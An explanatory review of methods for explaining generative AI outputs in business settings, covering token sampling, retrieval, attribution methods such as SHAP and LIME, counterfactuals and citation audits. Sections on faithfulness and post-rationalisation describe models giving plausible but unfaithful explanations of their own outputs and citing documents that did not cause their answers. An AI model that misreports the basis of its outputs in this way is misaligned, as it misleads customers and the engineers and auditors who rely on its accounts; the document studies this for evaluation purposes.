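# Explaining the Outputs of Generative AI Systems in Business and Customer Service: Methods and Their Evaluation

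## What does it mean to explain a generative AI system, and who needs the explanation?

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to a request. Businesses use systems that produce text to answer customers, to draft replies for support workers to check and send, and to take actions such as granting or refusing a refund. An explanation is information given to a person about why such a system produced a particular output, or why it behaves as it does.

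Research on explaining AI began before generative AI and focused mostly on classifiers, models that take an input and return one label from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "decline". *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) treats explaining generative AI as a field of its own. Surveys of explanation methods for language models already existed, but Schneider found no earlier review of generative AI as a whole. The paper lists what makes these systems harder to explain and what a good explanation of them should offer, such as help in verifying the output. It mostly leaves aside how people use explanations and how to evaluate them.

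### How a language model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. In an example in *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

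*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model gives raw scores of 2.0 to "cat", 1.0 to "ball" and 0.1 to "car". A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

With the temperature, τ, set to 1, this gives probabilities of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, so it picks "ball" about one time in four. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its own scores.) At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token.

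The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, as in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025):

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.36, or a log-probability of about −1.02. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of roughly 0.00003, or a log-probability of −10.5. A long answer therefore normally has a very low probability, which does not necessarily mean that its content is doubtful. The probability also applies to one exact wording, so "We cannot refund this order" and "This order does not qualify for a refund" each have a separate probability.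 For explanation, log-probabilities are mostly useful in comparison. For example, one can delete a sentence from the prompt, score the same answer again and see how far its log-probability drops.

### Retrieval and AI agents

A model's training data is unlikely to contain a particular shop's current returns policy. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply such information by fetching documents and adding them to the model's input. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: retrieving relevant material from an external collection, adding it to the user's question, and generating a response from both. An ordinary program does the first two. According to Schneider, this program runs the search and rewrites the prompt, putting an instruction such as "Answer based on the following content:" before the retrieved text.

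An AI agent is a generative model that can call tools and act in other software. The model only writes text. To look up an order, for example, it writes a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The surrounding application runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents an interface in which the request is a separate field of the model's message and the result is its own message, linked to the request by an identifier. A company that keeps these messages has a record of the agent's actions that does not depend on the model's account of them. The record can still contain the model's mistakes. OpenAI warns that a model may produce malformed arguments or invent parameters that the developer never defined.

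### A refused refund

In an invented but ordinary case, a customer asks a retailer's AI assistant for a refund 40 days after purchase. The assistant looks up the order with a tool call, which returns the purchase date and shows that the customer belongs to the loyalty scheme. It then retrieves a passage from the company's returns policy that sets a 30-day limit and does not mention loyalty members. The assistant writes a polite refusal.

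Should membership have made a difference, and did it? At least five people might want to know something of the kind, for different reasons.

| Person | Question about the refusal | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Why did I not get my money back, and would my membership or an earlier request have changed that? | Accept the refusal, supply a missing fact or contest it |
| Support worker | Is the refusal right, and what did the assistant base it on? | Check the policy, then uphold or overturn the refusal |
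| Quality supervisor | Does the assistant refuse all loyalty members who ask late, and is that what we want? | Review similar conversations; correct the policy text or the assistant's instructions |
| Engineer | Which part of the system produced the refusal: the instructions, the retrieved passage, the order record or the model? | Change that part and run the case again |
| Auditor | Do the records show what the system did, and do they match the reason the customer got? | Report a finding or require a correction |

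Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, adopts a broader list of audiences: developers, designers, owners, users, regulators and society. In this account, users want intelligibility and fairness, while regulators need formal justification and a system they can audit. Support workers fit the list badly because they use the system but also have to defend its output to someone else, often within minutes. Customers are also in an unusual position because they did not choose the system and may be legally entitled to reasons.

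### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose the customer asks why, and the assistant replies that the request came after the 30-day limit. That explanation is plausible in Herrera's sense, meaning that its audience finds it understandable and convincing. It is faithful only if it accurately reflects what caused the output.

An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. For example, the retailer's standing instructions, which the customer never sees, might also tell the assistant to refuse refunds on sale items. If this was a sale item, the assistant would have refused on day 20 too, so the reason it gave explains the refusal only in part, at best. Yet that reason states the policy correctly. Herrera treats agreement with the facts as a third property, truthfulness. The sale item shows why it needs a separate name, because a support worker who checks the explanation against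 the policy page will find nothing wrong.

The way a model generates text does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to produce plausible text. They describe a model's explanation of its own answer as a narrative made after the fact, which nobody can check the way they would check a log of the computation. The harm from an unfaithful explanation depends on who receives it. An engineer who believes the 30-day explanation will edit the wrong document. A customer who believes it will buy another sale item, ask for a refund within the 30 days and be refused again.

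Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the behaviour of the model as a whole. The customer and the support worker need local explanations. The supervisor needs something closer to a global one. However, Atakishiyev and colleagues use "global" for accounts of a model's internal mechanism, which a supervisor can do without if the pattern across a few hundred conversations is clear. Schneider also distinguishes between explaining a single attribute of an output and explaining all of them, which matters more for text than for labels. For example, someone could ask about the refund message why it is a refusal, why it sounds apologetic, or why it leaves out the loyalty scheme, and the three answers may have little in common.

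Explanation also differs from transparency. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review covering 45 empirical studies, defines transparency as openness about how a system operates, including its architecture and training data, and explainability as giving understandable reasons for a particular output. If the retailer published the assistant's full instructions and its entire policy, the customer still would not know which line led to the refusal. The review adds that transparency is widely seen as a prerequisite for explanation. In the refund case, that seems right for the engineer who has to find the cause, but the customer could receive a good explanation without reading any of those documents.

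### What the company can and cannot inspect

A retailer that rents its model sends text through a programming interface and gets text back, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls black-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the log-probabilities of the output tokens. White-box access includes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while processing a given text) and the gradients, which measure how a small change in any of these numbers would change the output.

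Companies can access a model's weights if they run an open-weight model, whose developer has released the weights for download. Barolo cautions that the developer may not have released the training data. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) noted that users could only query the most powerful models, which sometimes returned probabilities alongside the text. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even professional evaluators often get only a black-box interface, at the developer's discretion. An auditor the retailer hires is unlikely to get more access.

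The retailer cannot look inside the model, but it can inspect the instructions, order record, search results and tool calls. It can also change any one of these and run the request again. Almost any company can therefore use explanation methods that need only repeated queries, while methods that need gradients or activations require an open-weight model or the developer's help.

### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over directly

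In Herrera's example of the older kind of problem, a lender's model rejects a loan application. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, assigns −0.35 to the credit score of 580, −0.25 to the annual income of $25,000, −0.15 to existing debt and +0.10 to length of employment. A language model then puts these numbers into sentences for the applicant and adds that an income of around $43,000 would probably have changed the decision. This works because there is one decision to explain and a short list of named inputs that can each be changed separately.

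A refusal message might run to 80 tokens, each chosen from thousands of options. Schneider notes that a yes-or-no classifier produces a single bit of information to explain, while a generated artefact produces thousands or even millions. An influence score for the retrieved policy has to measure its influence on something specific. "The text" is too vague, and influence on the word "unfortunately" is of no interest. Somebody has to pick the property that matters, here presumably whether the message refuses the refund, and find a way to measure it.

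The output can also vary when the input does not, even with the temperature set to zero to remove random sampling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, researchers sent an open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The researchers traced the variation to how busy the server was. A server processes simultaneous requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding produces slightly different sums. With software that keeps the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test this software lengthened a job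 from 26 seconds to 42.

A company that rents its model cannot apply that fix itself, and it may not control the temperature either. Barolo notes that GPT-5 dropped the setting, and the reseller OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same of Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet. Long conversations make the problem worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that small differences compound from one turn to the next, even at temperature zero.

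*Explainable Generative AI* concludes from this randomness that explaining a generative system means accounting for the whole range of outputs it might produce, rather than justifying a single one. That seems too strong for customer service, where a customer who received one refusal wants the reason for that refusal. Still, if the assistant refuses in nine reruns out of ten, a good answer has to explain what made a refusal so likely. An engineer who removes the loyalty membership and reruns the case only once will learn very little from the result.

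The last difficulty is knowing where to look for the cause. Schneider quotes the forensic question "Was it the training, data, or model?", but a system with retrieval and tools has more possible causes than that. The refusal may come from the standing instructions, the retrieved policy, or an earlier tool call that returned the wrong purchase date. The model may also have learned a 30-day limit from other shops' returns pages in its training data, and might have applied it even without a policy in the prompt. Or the retailer may have a separate page that gives loyalty members 60 days, which the search failed to fetch. A method that scores the words of the prompt cannot score that page, because it was never in the prompt.

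## Can methods such as SHAP and LIME show which parts of a prompt shaped the answer?

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. SHAP and LIME, the best-known attribution methods, work without access to the model's internals. They change the input many times and calculate the scores from how the output changes. Both suit models that return a single number, such as the probability of a label, so applying them to a written refusal takes extra steps.

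### From a prompt to a number

Someone first has to split the prompt into units. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes MExGen, a framework developed largely at IBM Research that uses a grammar parser to divide text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. The user can exclude fixed wording, such as a template. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) suggests that units in a commercial system could be whole documents, sections of company policy or data about an individual. For the refund case, three units are enough: the purchase date, the policy passage and the loyalty status. The standing instructions then stay the same in every run, so an instruction to refuse refunds on sale items gets no score, even if it strongly influenced the answer.

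Next, the software removes units, either by deleting them or by putting something else in their place. Goethals and colleagues mostly use underscores, which signal to the model that some text was there. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAGent, a method that swaps in plausible alternative tokens. Deletion and replacement can test different things. If the software deletes the loyalty status, the assistant has no information about whether the customer is a member. Changing "member" to "not a member" tests whether membership made a difference, which is what the customer wanted to know.

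The method must then turn the answer to each altered prompt into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen averages the log-probabilities of the original answer's tokens given the altered prompt. This requires an interface that returns probabilities for tokens the model might not have chosen itself, which many rented models lack. If only text is available, MExGen has the model generate a new answer and measures its similarity to the original. One such measure is BERTScore, which compares the two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. In the MExGen tests, log-probabilities ranked the units differently from the text-based measures, so the choice of measure affects the explanation.

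Comparing answers by similarity is risky for refunds because "We can refund this order" and "We cannot refund this order" have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings. Goethals and colleagues instead pass each answer to a classifier that detects one chosen property, which here would be whether the message refuses the refund. With access to the model's probabilities, an engineer could also subtract the log-probability of a standard approval from that of the refusal. Scoring parts of the prompt by their effect on this difference gives a contrastive explanation, which covers why the assistant refused rather than approved.

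### Dividing the credit

Suppose a company measures support for the refusal, v, on a scale where a prompt with none of the three units scores 0. The purchase date alone gives 1, the policy alone gives 2, and both together give 6, because the assistant needs both to determine that 40 days is over the limit. Loyalty status adds nothing to any combination.

The simplest method removes one unit at a time. Without the date, support falls from 6 to 2, so the date scores 4. Without the policy, it falls to 1, so the policy scores 5. Loyalty status scores 0. These scores sum to 9, although there are only 6 points to explain. The date contributes 1 point on its own and the policy contributes 2, while the other 3 points appear only when both are present. Removing either unit loses those 3 points, so the method counts them twice.

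SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages what a unit adds over every order in which the units could arrive. The date adds 1 if it arrives before the policy and 4 if it arrives after, an average of 2.5. The policy adds 2 or 5, an average of 3.5. Loyalty status gets 0, and the total is 6. For n units, the score of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

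where the sum runs over every set S of the other units, and |S| is the number of units in S. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, list the properties that make this rule attractive. The scores add up to the total, units that contribute equally get equal scores, and a unit that never changes anything gets zero.

LIME fits a simple model to the altered prompts. It represents each one as a row z of ones and zeros for the units present and absent, and chooses the scores w that minimise

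Σ π(z) × [ w₀ + w·z − v(z) ]²

The weight π(z) is larger for prompts closer to the original, and many versions add a penalty that keeps the list of non-zero scores short. In the refund example, equal weights for all combinations give 2.5, 3.5 and 0 again, with a constant w₀ of −0.75. The fitted model predicts 5.25 for the full prompt, where the real value is 6. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists among LIME's weaknesses that its contributions need not add up to the model's output. The scores also depend on the weights. If the regression ignores prompts that lack both the date and the policy, the two non-zero scores become 4 and 5, the same as for removing one unit at a time.

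SHAP and LIME are closer than these descriptions suggest. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, is also a weighted regression. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, give its weight for a set of |S| units out of n, where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size:

π(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

With these weights, and a requirement that the scores add up to the total, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values.

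### What it costs

Each unit is either in the prompt or out of it, so n units make 2ⁿ prompts, and the exact Shapley formula uses all of them. Three units need 8 runs of the model, while 20 sentences need more than a million. Naudot and colleagues point out that the number of runs would be even higher if the software didn't store each result for reuse. They also warn that this much computation is harder to manage with reasoning models, which write out their intermediate steps on every run.

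One way to reduce the number of model runs is to remove only neighbouring units together. Naudot and colleagues slide a small window along the prompt, compute Shapley values inside it and leave the rest of the text in place. MExGen has a similar option, and another based on LIME that limits the number of altered prompts to a multiple of the number of units, such as ten times as many.

| Method | Runs for 10 units | Runs for 20 units | Runs for 40 units |
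|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit at a time | 11 | 21 | 41 |
| Sliding window of three units | up to 64 | up to 144 | up to 304 |
| MExGen regression, ten prompts per unit | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

If the answers vary and the company runs each prompt five times, all these numbers grow fivefold. Using windows also brings back the double counting if the order record and the policy passage are far apart in the prompt. No window then contains both, so the method never removes them together, and the date scores 4 and the policy 5.

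Grouping words helps more than any of this. MExGen scores sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. If a 400-word prompt has 20 sentences and the two most important contain 40 words in total, removing one unit at a time would take about 60 runs, compared with 400 for removing every word separately.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) introduced TokenSHAP, which relies on random sampling. It tests every version of the prompt with exactly one token missing, plus a random selection of other token combinations. A token's score is the average similarity of the new answers to the original answer when the token is present, minus the average when it is absent. This is not quite the Shapley formula, because it weights all combinations equally. The results agree for two tokens but can differ for more. The estimates became clearly better than those from small samples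 only once the sample reached about 40% of all combinations, which is still about 420,000 runs for 20 tokens.

### How well the scores do in tests

Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether TokenSHAP scored them lower than the original words. It scored them 0.033 lower on average, compared with 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 when scores were assigned at random. Random scores should show no gap on average, so the 0.017 suggests that noise alone can produce a gap of about that size, and TokenSHAP's gap was only 0.016 larger.

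Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the parts of the input that each method scored highest and measured how much the answer changed. A larger change meant that the method had better identified the parts that mattered. On news summaries by a small model, MExGen's regression scored 14.7, removing one unit at a time scored 14.1, and PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, scored 10.7. With a larger model and other articles, the figures were 31.7, 28.3 and 30.7, respectively. The regression beat one-at-a-time removal in all five combinations of model and dataset, sometimes narrowly. For a company that wants a rough answer with little computation, removing one unit at a time is a sensible place to start.

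They also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, who judged that scores based on BERTScore explained the summaries better than scores based on log-probabilities. But the practitioners saw only highlighted text and could not tell what the model had used, so their votes measure the explanations' plausibility.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2026) presents gSMILE, a version of LIME that measures changes in meaning. It places words in a space where related words lie close together, then measures the difference between two texts as the smallest total distance the words of one would have to move to become the words of the other. gSMILE uses this distance both to weight each altered prompt and to measure how much the answer changed. Dehghani marked the key words in ten prompts by hand and tested whether gSMILE ranked them above the rest. On a scale where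 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.84 with GPT and Llama and 0.88 with Claude. This test again measures plausibility, since the model may have relied on words other than those a person considers key.

A more direct check is how well the fitted regression predicts the model's behaviour. For the six-word prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the regression explained about 70% of the variation in the answers with 32 altered prompts, but 24% to 43%, depending on the model, with 256. A simple sum of word effects therefore describes even a very short prompt poorly. Dehghani also found that the method took between 119 and 373 seconds for 60 altered prompts. Ordinary LIME took nearly as long, because most of the time was spent running the model.

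gSMILE works on images as well. Dehghani removed words from an editing instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", ran the image model each time and measured how far the result had moved from the original edit. The comparison used DINOv2, a vision model that represents an image's content as numbers. "Snowing" had by far the most influence. The regression explained 72% of the variation for one editing model, 62% for another and 13% for a third that performed poorly at the editing itself. The scores cover the whole picture, so a retailer could learn which word changed a product photo, though not which word changed the colour of the sleeve.

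### Combinations and trained explainers

Interaction methods score combinations of units separately, so they can show that the date and the policy mattered mainly together, which a single score per unit cannot. In the refund example, they would give 1 to the date, 2 to the policy and 3 to the pair, so an engineer could see much more about how the refusal came about. Earlier methods could handle only about 20 units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this to about 1,000 by using the fact that few combinations have much effect.

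For 100 units, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find combinations of up to five. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth. They found that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Their method hides random sets of units, trains decision trees to predict the model's output from the remaining units, and uses the trees to identify the important combinations. It predicted the output about 15% to 25% better than a regression with one score per unit. They also report that SHAP scores for long inputs predicted the output less accurately than a constant guess. Even 2,000 runs are too many for a live chat, but an engineer could use that many to investigate a fault that affects hundreds of customers.

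Other researchers do the heavy computation in advance by training a second, smaller model to produce the scores. Seq2SHAP, from Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP. It explains multiple-choice answers about images and reads the model's internal states, so it does not work on a model that a business can reach only through a provider's service. The method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and answers. The researchers train one network to recognise which prompts and answers belong together, then use it to train another that picks out the influential sentences. After training, an explanation requires no further calls to the original model. They describe the method as observational rather than causal, so a sentence could score highly because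 it usually accompanies such answers, even if removing it would not change the answer.

### Gradients and attention

A company with white-box access can avoid most of these runs by using gradients, because one gradient calculation scores every input token. The gradient shows how much a small change in each token's numerical representation would change a chosen number, such as the log-probability of a token in the refusal. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes common variants. Input-times-gradient multiplies the gradient by the token's representation, while gradient SHAP combines gradients from several points between a neutral baseline and the real input.

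Results can depend heavily on which gradient variant is used. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared several on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, using a combined measure of faithfulness where higher is better. Input-times-gradient scored 29.15 in one setting, where the plain gradient scored −3.27, but only 1.69 in another. Gradients also describe the effect of small changes, so they may not capture the joint effect of a date and a policy. Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second-order terms, which capture how the gradient itself changes, and report better results than earlier methods.

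Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, because the model already calculates them as it runs. They are the proportions in which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) cautions that raw attention does not always reflect what drove the output, since a token can receive a lot of attention and have little effect on the answer. Methods such as AttnLRP, which *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes, instead trace relevance backwards through the model's layers.

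A retailer that rents a closed model without access to its gradients cannot solve the problem by running the same prompt through an open-weight model. The open-weight model's gradients would help explain only its own response, and it may have refused for other reasons or not refused at all.

### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. In a lending example from Goethals and colleagues, a rejected applicant learns that asking for $16,000 less would have secured the loan. For generated text, Goethals and colleagues treat the model and a classifier of its answers as one system, then search for a small set of prompt units whose removal or replacement changes the classification. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, the comparison has to use probabilities or averages over repeated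 runs. If the assistant refuses 18 times out of 20 with the original prompt and twice out of 20 after an edit, the edit clearly made a difference.

Suppose the assistant refuses whenever support exceeds 3. Removing the date leaves 2 and removing the policy leaves 1, so either removal reverses the refusal. These two counterfactuals are equally short, and neither helps the customer, who cannot remove the company's policy from the prompt. Changing the purchase date from 40 days ago to 25 is more helpful, and trying the days in between would show exactly where the answer changes. Changing the membership in the same way would answer the question about loyalty.

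A language model can also propose the edits. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a text, rewrites it as little as possible to obtain the opposite label, and then labels the rewritten text. The last step matters most because it tests whether the edit changes the label instead of assuming that it does.

The case studies by Goethals and colleagues covered political leaning, toxicity and sentiment. A refund decision should be easier to classify than any of these, but an edit that changes the assistant's decision may contradict the refund policy. If adding "I am very upset" turns a refusal into a refund, the engineer should know, but the customer should probably not receive it as advice.

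### Unstable scores and unnatural prompts

*Explainable Generative AI* argues that methods designed for classifiers often give unstable or non-reproducible explanations when applied directly to generative models. Dehghani's results offer some support. Adding three asterisks to the end of a prompt should not matter, yet the scores before and after overlapped by only 0.62 for GPT, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude, where 1 means identical.

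Part of the variation comes from random sampling, both in the model's answers and in the choice of altered prompts. Naudot and colleagues show that if the same combination gives different answers on different runs, Shapley scores may not add up to the total. Storing one answer per combination makes them add up again, but it also makes the system look less random than it is. Averaging several answers makes the scores more stable but doesn't guarantee that they add up. But randomness does not seem to explain all of the variation. When Dehghani repeated the calculation ten times on one unchanged prompt, the word scores varied little, with standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.066.

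The asterisks may also have changed the model's output, in which case the shift in scores would accurately reflect the model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Goethals and colleagues cite several studies in which minor changes to a prompt altered the output significantly. An engineer can check for this by comparing the answers to the two prompts. If the scores differ but the answers barely do, the explanation method is probably at fault.

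The objection about unnatural prompts seems harder to answer. A prompt with half its words missing is unlike anything a customer would send, so the model's response to it may reveal little about the original answer. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method and suggest retraining on the model's real answers to cut-up prompts. Removing larger units helps, since a prompt that lacks one whole sentence usually still reads normally. Removing only a few units at a time, as MExGen does, also helps. Replacing facts with other realistic facts avoids the problem almost entirely, but then the score depends on the replacement. In a refund request, changing the purchase date to 39 days ago would make the date look irrelevant, while changing it to yesterday would make it look decisive. Palikhe and colleagues note that it remains unclear how to choose such a baseline for SHAP. For a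 refund, it could be a date just inside the policy's limit.

### Who can use a heat map of words?

Most of these methods present their scores as a heat map, in which darker shading marks more influential words. If the policy passage is dark, the engineer can edit it and run the case again. If a stray phrase in the retrieved text is dark, its effect is worth testing too. An auditor can use the heat map to look for possible bias. In Dehghani's tests, GPT-3.5 gave more weight to "women" than to "men" in otherwise identical questions, which doesn't prove bias but is a reason to investigate further.

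A support worker with a few minutes per case needs to know whether the refusal is right. Shading on "30" and "days" may point to the relevant passage, but it does not show whether the refusal is right. *ContextCite* (2024) scores whole retrieved passages, which would save the worker some reading. The supervisor cares about patterns across conversations, and a heat map describes only one. The heat map would be nearly useless to the customer, because most of the shaded text would be instructions and records that the customer has never seen. A tested counterfactual would help the customer more, such as a statement that the same request would have succeeded ten days earlier.

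## Can a system show which sources its answer came from?

Many AI assistants already show sources, usually as a numbered link after each statement. Suppose the retailer's assistant ends its refusal with a link to the returns policy. The link could mean that the search fetched the policy, that the policy supports the refusal, or that the policy caused the assistant to refuse. Source attribution covers both support and cause, and a citation can be right about only one of them.

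*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement. The citation is faithful only if the system also retrieved the document and the document causally affected the statement. In the paper's example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned it in training and then found a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader cannot tell which happened.

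A document can also cause a statement without supporting it. If the policy's 30-day limit applied only to electronics and the customer had bought a coat, no passage would support the refusal, but the electronics passage might well have caused it. A support worker deciding whether to uphold a refusal mainly needs to know whether any passage supports it, while an engineer who wants to stop wrong refusals needs to find the passage that caused them.

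### How systems produce citations

A company can easily check whether its system retrieved a cited document by comparing the citation with the search log. Whether the citation is evidence of anything more depends on how the system produced it.

Often the model writes the citations itself. The software numbers the retrieved passages, and the prompt or the model's training leads it to put a number after each statement. Some providers build this into their interfaces. For example, Anthropic's Citations API returns references to exact characters in the source document, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). A citation written along with the answer may reflect what the model used, but this isn't guaranteed.

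Other systems add citations after the model has written its answer, by searching for a passage that matches each statement. Wallat and colleagues consider these citations unfaithful by design, because the search plays no part in writing the answer. The citations can still be correct, which may be all the support worker needs.

Software can find out what caused a statement by removing whole documents from the prompt, much as SHAP and LIME remove words or sentences. Few companies would do this for every message.

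### How often cited pages support the answer

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Every statement about the outside world counts as needing support, however obvious it is. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole statement but its citations together do.

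An assistant might write a refusal with three sentences. In the first, it says the order is 40 days old and the limit is 30 days, and cites the order record and the policy, which each support half of the sentence. In the second, it says loyalty members have the same limit and cites the policy, which does not mention them. In the third, it offers an exchange and cites nothing. Only the first sentence is fully supported by its citations, so recall is 1/3. Two of the three citations support their sentences, so precision is 2/3. The assistant could raise recall by citing every document after every sentence, but precision would fall.

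Liu and colleagues used human judges. Most later audits, including *DeepTRACE* (2025), *ReportBench* (2025) and the study by Onweller and colleagues, have used AI judges. Two audits examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions.

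| Study | System | What the study counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four AI search engines, 2023 | Citations that support their sentence | 74.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same four | Sentences fully supported | 51.5% |
| *DeepTRACE* | AI search engines, 2025 | Accurate citations | 40–68% |
| *ReportBench* | OpenAI Deep Research, 2025 | Cited statements that match their source | 79% |
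| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models as research agents, 2026 | Cited statements that pass a fact check | 39–77% |
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Claims supported by the cited pages | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | Cited statements supported by a cited page | 57% |

The two results for AI Overviews are less contradictory than they look. More than a third of the overviews Xu and colleagues collected were about sport, and they counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues asked longer and harder questions. Their 57% figure also excludes uncited statements, although about a fifth of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

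The AI judges also differed in how often they agreed with people. In samples of 100 verdicts, the judge used by Xu and colleagues agreed on 98, and the one used by Agnoli and colleagues on 81. When the second judge disagreed, it was usually too strict, so the 57% is corrected up from 47%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight AI judges on deliberately difficult citations. The best scored 0.75 out of 1 on factual support, and the differences between judges were within the margin of error. A company that measures its citations with an AI judge should have people check a sample.

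More accurate answers do not necessarily come with better citations. In tests of Google's AI Overviews by the AI company Oumi, accuracy rose to 91% after Google moved to its Gemini 3 model, The Decoder reported. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google called the tests flawed and unlike real searches, according to TechSpot. Agnoli and colleagues also found Oumi's classifier too strict, though that alone would not explain the increase.

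More searching may not help either. When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from 2 tool calls per report to 150, the share of its cited statements that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a quick look at the sources would not have revealed the problem.

These audits cover answers drawn from the web. A retailer's assistant that searches a few dozen pages written by the company should have an easier task, but the retailer would have to measure its own rates to confirm this.

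### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better than the rest, and those with no citations scored about the same as those with citations. One explanation the researchers offer is that the answers come mostly from what the model learned in training, though they cannot confirm this from their data.

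A model can produce an answer from memory and then attach a document that seems to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. To test for it, they asked Command R+, a model built to give cited answers, questions that people had typed into Google. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked again. The phrase alone adds no useful information, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

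In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

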